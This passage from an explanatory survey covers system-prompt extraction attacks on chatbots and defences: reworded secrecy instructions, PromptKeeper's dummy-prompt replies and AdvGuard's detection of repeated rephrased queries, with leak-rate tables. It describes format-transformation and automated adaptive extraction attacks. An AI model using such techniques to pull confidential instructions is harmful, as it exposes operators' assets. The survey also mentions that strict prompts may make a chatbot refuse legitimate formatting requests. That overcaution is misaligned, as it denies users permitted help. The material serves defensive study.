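The wording of a secrecy instruction can matter as much as whether there is one. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that the models consistently protected against direct requests. They then asked seven models for the same information in other output formats, and many that had refused the direct request complied.

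As a defence, a reasoning model rewrote each prompt before use. The rewritten prompt listed explicit rules that banned even partial disclosure, covered requests to transform the text, and took priority over any format the user asked for. It did not name particular formats. The table shows how often the models leaked something in the family of formats with the highest average leak rate.

| Model | Before rewording | After rewording |
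|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 95.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral Small | 70.1% | 16.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Granite 4.0 | 53.9% | 19.6% |

The average leak rate fell from about 80% to 39%, but the benefit varied widely. On Llama-3-8B, the leak rate for another family of formats was 78.3% both before and after rewording. Sahu and colleagues say the improvement reduces the risk of leakage but does not eliminate it.

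Rewording the prompt takes little work, because the operator does it once and doesn't have to retrain the model. But the experiment measured only leaks, and a stricter prompt could also make a chatbot refuse legitimate requests to format its answers.

The results show that refusing a direct request is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, since all 46 prompts passed that test. The filter that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito evaluated similarly recognised the prompt's original wording but missed altered forms. Das and colleagues' filter also looks for matching text, and their requests asked for the exact wording, so their low leak rates don't show how it would handle other forms.

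### Hiding the fact that a filter has acted

When a filter visibly blocks a reply, the block itself can reveal information, as padding errors did in Vaudenay's attack. *PromptKeeper* (2025) describes a chatbot defence that tries to remove this signal. It uses a statistical test to decide whether a reply leaks information about the system prompt. If so, it generates another reply with a dummy prompt, so the user sees what looks like an ordinary answer instead of an error.

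This is closer to a cryptographic defence than a plain refusal is, because it aims to make two cases indistinguishable to the attacker. But it covers only the replies that the test flags. Ordinary replies must still depend on the real prompt.

The test can also flag harmless replies. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, *PromptKeeper* scored between 2.53 and 5.85 for leakage, but only 3.99 to 5.57 for usefulness, compared with at least 6.00 for added instructions. They explain that the test relies on ordinary replies having fairly similar probabilities, which isn't true for many of the open-ended questions real chatbots answer. A user who triggers a false alarm gets an answer generated with the dummy prompt, which lacks the operator's instructions.

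### Watching for related queries

An operator can also look for signs of an attack in the questions. Decrypting the ECB cookie takes thousands of nearly identical requests, which would be easy to notice. Some attacks on chatbots show a similar pattern, and *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system built to detect it.

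AdvGuard first gives each message a risk score and blocks obvious extraction attempts. It then compares every remaining message with earlier ones from the same session, using embeddings, and links it to the most similar one if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Linked messages form groups. The score of a group C is the sum of the similarities wᵢⱼ along its links:

s(C) = Σ wᵢⱼ

An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a large group with a high score. A customer who keeps revising the same letter may too, so a high score alone doesn't prove an attack. AdvGuard uses a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then examines how the messages in each group are linked. If the network classifies a group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks further queries in that session.

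Nayan and colleagues combined messages from four kinds of attack with five collections of harmless ones. AdvGuard detected between 91.14% and 100% of the attack messages. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless messages in most tests and never more than 3.4%. When they mixed attacks into ordinary multi-turn conversations, it detected every attack, with false-alarm rates between 1.34% and 3.42%.

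AdvGuard was also tested on four open models against two automated attacks that adapted their queries to the replies. The attacks recovered between 73% and 95% of the prompts exactly without a defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. Checking a message took 33 milliseconds on average.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms if attacks are rare. In the mixed tests, one message in ten was an attack. Suppose AdvGuard screens a million messages, detecting 95% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless messages.

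| Share of attacks | Attacks detected | False alarms | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | about 1% |

The second row is probably closer to an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The operator would then need a further check before blocking anyone for long.

AdvGuard also can't analyse a group until it contains 30 messages, while verbatim extraction can succeed with one. Before that, it relies on its risk score for single messages, which on its own detected at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests but only 69% in another.

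Nayan and colleagues don't claim that AdvGuard guarantees confidentiality. They exclude attacks that coordinate several accounts or use side channels such as response times. Like Heal-the-BREACH, AdvGuard makes repetitive attacks conspicuous, so it protects best against attacks that need many related queries.

### Why the same defence can succeed in one test and fail in another

The plain instruction reduced extraction from GPT-4.1 to 0% in Das and colleagues' experiment, yet GPT-4.1-mini leaked in up to 97.8% of cases in Sahu and colleagues' tests. The experiments used different models from the same family and defined a successful extraction differently. Das and colleagues required a close match to the entire prompt, while Sahu and colleagues counted any disclosure, including a fragment or a paraphrase. A reply that revealed one confidential rule from a long prompt could therefore count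 as a success under the second definition but not the first.

The two studies also used different attacks. Das and colleagues tried a handful of fixed requests, and a sandwich of instructions kept the success rate on Falcon-3 to 6% or less. Nayan and colleagues tested a similar defence, with instructions around the user's message, against automated attacks that search for a request that works. These attacks still recovered 55% to 63% of prompts exactly on a Falcon-3 model. A defence that stops a few fixed requests may therefore fail against an automated search.

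Even a result of zero leaves some uncertainty. If none of 200 prompts leaked, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate a run of 200 without a leak would happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This calculation covers only chance variation under the same conditions, so it does not apply to a new kind of request. A proof of chosen-plaintext security, by contrast, covers every strategy that an attacker with realistic computing power could use within the rules of the game.

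The choice of model may matter most. The strongest models in Serpa and colleagues' test kept their code secret with only a strict instruction to protect them, while most of the others disclosed it. Many of the defence experiments used small open models, which researchers can inspect and modify. These experiments may underestimate how well an instruction works on the best current models, and they don't show whether a system vector would preserve those models' more complex behaviour.

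### Is a system prompt worth keeping secret?

Willison has argued that protecting system prompts isn't worth the effort. A competitor can learn much of what a chatbot does by using it, which supports this view. Many prompts are also public already. Serpa and colleagues point to GitHub collections of prompts extracted from more than 30 AI products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit.

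Some companies publish their prompts. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its consumer apps, and xAI has released Grok's prompt. *Just Ask* notes that two programming assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are open source, so anyone can read their prompts. Publishing a prompt lets users see which rules the product follows.

Many developers nevertheless treat prompts as property. Zhuang and colleagues stress that writing a good prompt takes extensive testing and expert knowledge. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* calls prompts developer assets that may contain a company's know-how, brand style or compliance rules.

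The companies that host such applications disagree on how serious a leak is. All six platforms acknowledged Yang and colleagues' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards for some of them. OpenAI states in its public policy that model safety issues don't fit well in a bug bounty programme because developers can't fix them one by one.

The case for secrecy is strongest for long, technical prompts. Ordinary replies quickly reveal a simple persona, but Li and colleagues found that they reveal few of the specific terms in a complex prompt, so keeping the text private could delay a competitor. The case is weaker for a short prompt whose effect is obvious to any user.

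A defence's side effects also matter. An operator loses little by adding a carefully worded instruction, and moving credentials and permission checks into code is worthwhile even if the prompt is public. A system vector that lowers a chatbot's usefulness score from about 7 to about 4 is much harder to justify, because it gives every customer worse answers to stop a few competitors from reading the instructions.
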